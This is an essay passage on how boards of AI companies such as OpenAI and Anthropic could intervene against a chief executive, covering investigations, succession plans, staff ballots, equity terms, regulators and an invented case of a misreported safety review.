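Resistance to a decision depends on how badly it hurts the people able to resist it. An employee waiting for a share sale loses the same amount whether or not the chief executive lied. An unsafe model might injure people outside the company, but they have no equity to protect and no labour to withdraw. In 2023 the staff had not seen the board's evidence when they signed their letter, so they could not tell whether the dismissal was justified.

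Fried expects trustees who can lose their posts to "back off" when investors strongly object, and counts this in Anthropic's favour. This helps when the trustees have misjudged something, but they would also back off from a necessary decision. So it is useful to ask whether each possible reform only makes the board stronger or also makes mistakes easier to catch.

### What directors could do before they vote

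A board that can only dismiss its chief executive has to choose between tolerating a problem and starting a fight over who runs the company. A board that also has smaller powers can avoid this choice. It might halt a release, have the safety team report to it directly, or suspend the executive on full pay during an investigation. Few people would resign over a three-week launch delay, and the board can reverse the decision if it is mistaken.

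The drawback of small steps is that an executive whom the directors distrust stays in place and knows they are watching. Sutskever raised this objection when Toner suggested something like a year's probation for Altman. The Market Basket case provides some evidence in favour of small steps. Its directors made written demands for months before they suspended anyone. Demoulas did not give in, but the directors had a record to show the court.

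OpenAI's board also relied on one executive's screenshots and never asked Altman for his side. Independent fact-finding addresses this failure. An outside lawyer or retired judge who reports only to directors uninvolved in the dispute can collect documents and interview both sides. The accused executive should see the main evidence and answer it before the vote.

An investigation takes time, and each interview makes a leak more likely. The retired judge at Market Basket took 18 months to finish an investigation, which ended in 2010. A modern AI company would replace its models several times in that period. Answering a narrower question, such as whether a particular review was finished and who knew, might take ten days. OpenAI's investigation came too late, after Altman had already returned.

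Directors should also write their reasons before they vote. In 2023 the directors gave one vague sentence about candour and then said nothing, and other people supplied their own explanations. A useful statement would give two or three examples that the directors know first-hand, include the executive's reply, and admit what remains uncertain. The experiments on framing and disclosure suggest that this would help, though it could lead to defamation claims or help identify a confidential source. Writing the statement also tests the case for dismissal, because directors who can't agree on two examples to publish are probably not ready to dismiss anyone.

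The lack of a committed successor hurt the board as much as any other factor in 2023. Murati took the job and then used it to bring Altman back. A successor should read the evidence, agree in writing to take over, and be willing to tell staff why. Preferably, the successor should not be a main witness, since an executive who stands to inherit the job has a motive to make the case look strong. Boards can reduce the need for secrecy by reviewing an emergency succession plan every year, so that asking a candidate about it doesn't reveal that the board is considering a change.

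Having a successor is no guarantee. Nvidia had an interim chief executive from inside the company, and Jensen Huang still returned after 11 days.

Contact with staff and main investors is the option most likely to compromise secrecy. If directors consult them about a dismissal, somebody may warn the chief executive. In a listed company such as Anthropic, American disclosure rules also bar the board from giving selected investors important news unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who know it can't trade. But much of the benefit comes from routine contact unrelated to a dismissal. OpenAI's staff hardly knew Toner or McCauley. If independent directors had met the research teams every month and spoken to Microsoft every quarter, staff and investors would have had at least some basis for trusting them, and the directors might have predicted the revolt. However, directors who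 spend a lot of time with staff and investors may come to share their views.

### Changing what staff and suppliers stand to lose

A confidential ballot would protect employees from the pressure of a public list of names. An outside organisation could ask them to choose between the old chief executive, a new one with a new board, and waiting for an investigation. OpenAI's staff letter did not list these as separate choices, so a ballot would give directors much better information.

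It might also give them an unwelcome answer. Staff voting in secret would not have to fear their colleagues, but they would still have the share sale to consider. If 85 per cent backed the old chief executive in a secret ballot, that would be harder to resist than a letter signed by 96 per cent. Timing also matters a lot, because a vote on the first night would mostly measure shock. No AI company seems to have tried this in a leadership dispute. The closest example is Anthropic's special class of employee shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

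Equity is harder to fix. A company can promise never to punish critics by taking back equity they have already earned, and let someone independent decide disputed cases. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024 at almost no financial cost. A company that makes this promise loses one way to punish people who leak, although it could still sue over trade secrets. It could also hold share sales on a fixed timetable, so that a dismissal would be less likely to fall weeks before the only chance to sell. Investors would still set the price and would cut it in a crisis. Staff would also still have an interest in the company's value, and removing that interest would defeat most of the purpose of giving them equity.

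Supply contracts could at least protect the company's access to computing power. A cloud provider might promise the same amount at the same price for a year after any change of chief executive, though it would want something in return. A promise not to hire the company's staff would help even more, but competition law makes many such promises illegal.

Contracts can also easily work against a justified intervention. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A leadership fight that drove customers away for a few months could put some of that money in doubt, even if Google had no opinion about who should be in charge.

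A company can depend more on cash it holds than on a promise. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Later trading between investors doesn't change that sum, so a steep fall in the share price after a dismissal would not stop the company paying its bills that month.

### Could a regulator step in?

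In a dispute between a board and its company, a regulator could in principle see the confidential evidence and say whether the directors had acted reasonably. OpenAI has the beginnings of such an arrangement. Under the memorandum, senior people from the business must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of its right to appoint directors. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

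According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could also intervene if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The group wants the attorneys general to insist on written records made at the time of each important safety decision. That seems sensible, since a chief executive would find it harder to misreport a review if a signed record of it existed elsewhere.

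These powers suit slow decisions. The notice rule doesn't cover dismissing or reinstating a chief executive, and 21 days is four times as long as the whole 2023 dispute. An attorney general also can't order engineers to stay. Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit, didn't have to make a similar agreement to restructure.

A government may also have its own reasons for wanting a particular person in charge, as President Trump's call for Huang's return to Nvidia suggests, so a regulator should not choose the chief executive. It will be most useful as a backstop if it has only narrow powers, such as checking that an investigation took place and that the public summary is accurate.

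### Which designs help only when the board is right?

Long supply contracts and a committed successor strengthen the board whether or not its reasons are good, so they help if the chief executive is dangerous but do harm if the directors are mistaken. Advance contact with investors can have the same effect if its only purpose is to line up support. A well-written statement partly favors justified interventions because it gives critics something to check, but a persuasive board can also write well about a weak case.

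Fact-finding can stop a mistaken intervention before it starts. Temporary powers limit the damage if one goes ahead. Ballots and secure equity let people on either side say what they think with less fear, though they can't make anyone well informed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that boards attempt 100 interventions, 60 of them justified, and that staff and investors defeat half of the 100 regardless of merit. One reform would insulate boards so well that resistance defeats only a tenth of interventions. Another would require an independent investigation, which would stop 30 of the 40 mistaken attempts but also 6 of the 60 justified ones. After seeing the findings, staff would defeat only a third of the justified interventions that go ahead, but still half of the mistaken ones.

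| Arrangement (invented figures) | Justified interventions that survive | Mistaken interventions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 30 | 20 |
| Insulated board | 54 | 36 |
| Investigation first | 36 | 5 |

If a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a justified one does good, the investigation is clearly better, with a net score of 31 against 18 for the insulated board. But the insulated board saves 18 more justified interventions and 31 more mistaken ones, so it is better if a justified intervention does more than about 1.7 times (31 ÷ 18) as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

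Much of the disagreement is about that ratio. Someone who thinks an AI company could cause a catastrophe will put it far above 1.7 and want strong, insulated guardians. Fried would put it lower because he worries more about what guardians and their unknown successors might do over several decades. The calculation also assumes that insulated boards are right as often as before. Directors who know that nobody can stop them may well become careless, which would weaken the case for insulation. Since hardly anyone can estimate these numbers, it seems wise to start with reforms that help in both cases, and to add insulation only for narrow decisions such as halting a release.

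### A misreported safety review, step by step

In this invented example, an AI company plans to release a model in nine days. The chief executive has told the board that the safety team finished its review. A researcher then shows a director an internal message suggesting that the team stopped halfway.

A safer start than asking the chief executive is for the director to have the company's lawyer preserve all records about the release, and to ask the head of safety for the signed review, as a board might before any launch. Neither request accuses anyone or exposes the researcher. Asking the chief executive would be fair and might settle the matter quickly, since the message may be out of date, but it would also give a dishonest executive time to alter records and look for the person who talked.

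By Tuesday evening no signed review has arrived. The directors should now halt the release, because the missing review is reason enough whether or not anybody lied. At OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee could do this on its own authority. The chief executive will realise that something is wrong, so the board gives up some secrecy, but the model was the urgent danger. If someone merely filed the review in the wrong place, the company has lost a few days.

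The board then asks an outside lawyer to find out whether the review was finished, what the chief executive knew, and what he told the directors. The need for secrecy and the need to consult people conflict most at this step. If each person who knows about the inquiry has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is 17 per cent with six people and 60 per cent with thirty, but six may be too few to establish the truth. The lawyer can begin with documents, then interview the few people who worked on the review, and speak to the chief executive near the end, showing him the evidence and giving him two days to respond.

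Three explanations for what he said would have looked the same on Monday. He might have repeated in good faith what a manager told him, in which case the board corrects the record, changes how safety results reach it, and keeps him. If he was careless, the directors might have the safety team report to them and warn him in writing. If he knew the review was unfinished and said otherwise, they have a strong case for dismissing him.

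If the chief executive knew, the directors approach a successor who was not a witness and show her the findings. If she refuses to defend the decision in public, they should find somebody else or reconsider before the vote. They tell the main supplier and the largest investor in confidence the evening before the announcement, and ask them to keep services running. Telling them a week earlier would allow proper planning, but it would also give them time to warn the chief executive or organise against the board. If a supplier's refusal would be fatal, though, the board may have to take that risk.

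OpenAI's directors would also need legal advice on whether dismissing someone for a false safety report counts as a safety and security issue. If it does, the mission-only rule forbids them to consider shareholders' losses. A recommendation from the safety committee would make it easier to argue that the dismissal counts, because the rule covers the committee's decisions.

The directors vote and announce the result after the stock market closes on a Tuesday, so everyone will be at work the next morning. They publish a summary of the findings with the chief executive's reply. Within the hour, they and the new chief executive take questions from staff. They don't name the researcher, and the summary relies on documents that several people could have supplied.

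The staff may revolt anyway. The directors can offer a confidential ballot a week later, once people have had time to read the findings. They should already have agreed on what would change their minds, such as new evidence that the chief executive told the truth. A long list of signatures on the first night should not sway them. They should pay more attention to threats to resign from the few engineers who keep the models secure, because losing those engineers could itself be dangerous.

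If the company really is about to collapse, even directors who care only about the mission may have to take him back. They should then bargain for conditions that will still hold after he returns. The safety team would report to the board, an outside evaluator would examine the model, and the release would stay on hold until the team had finished its review.
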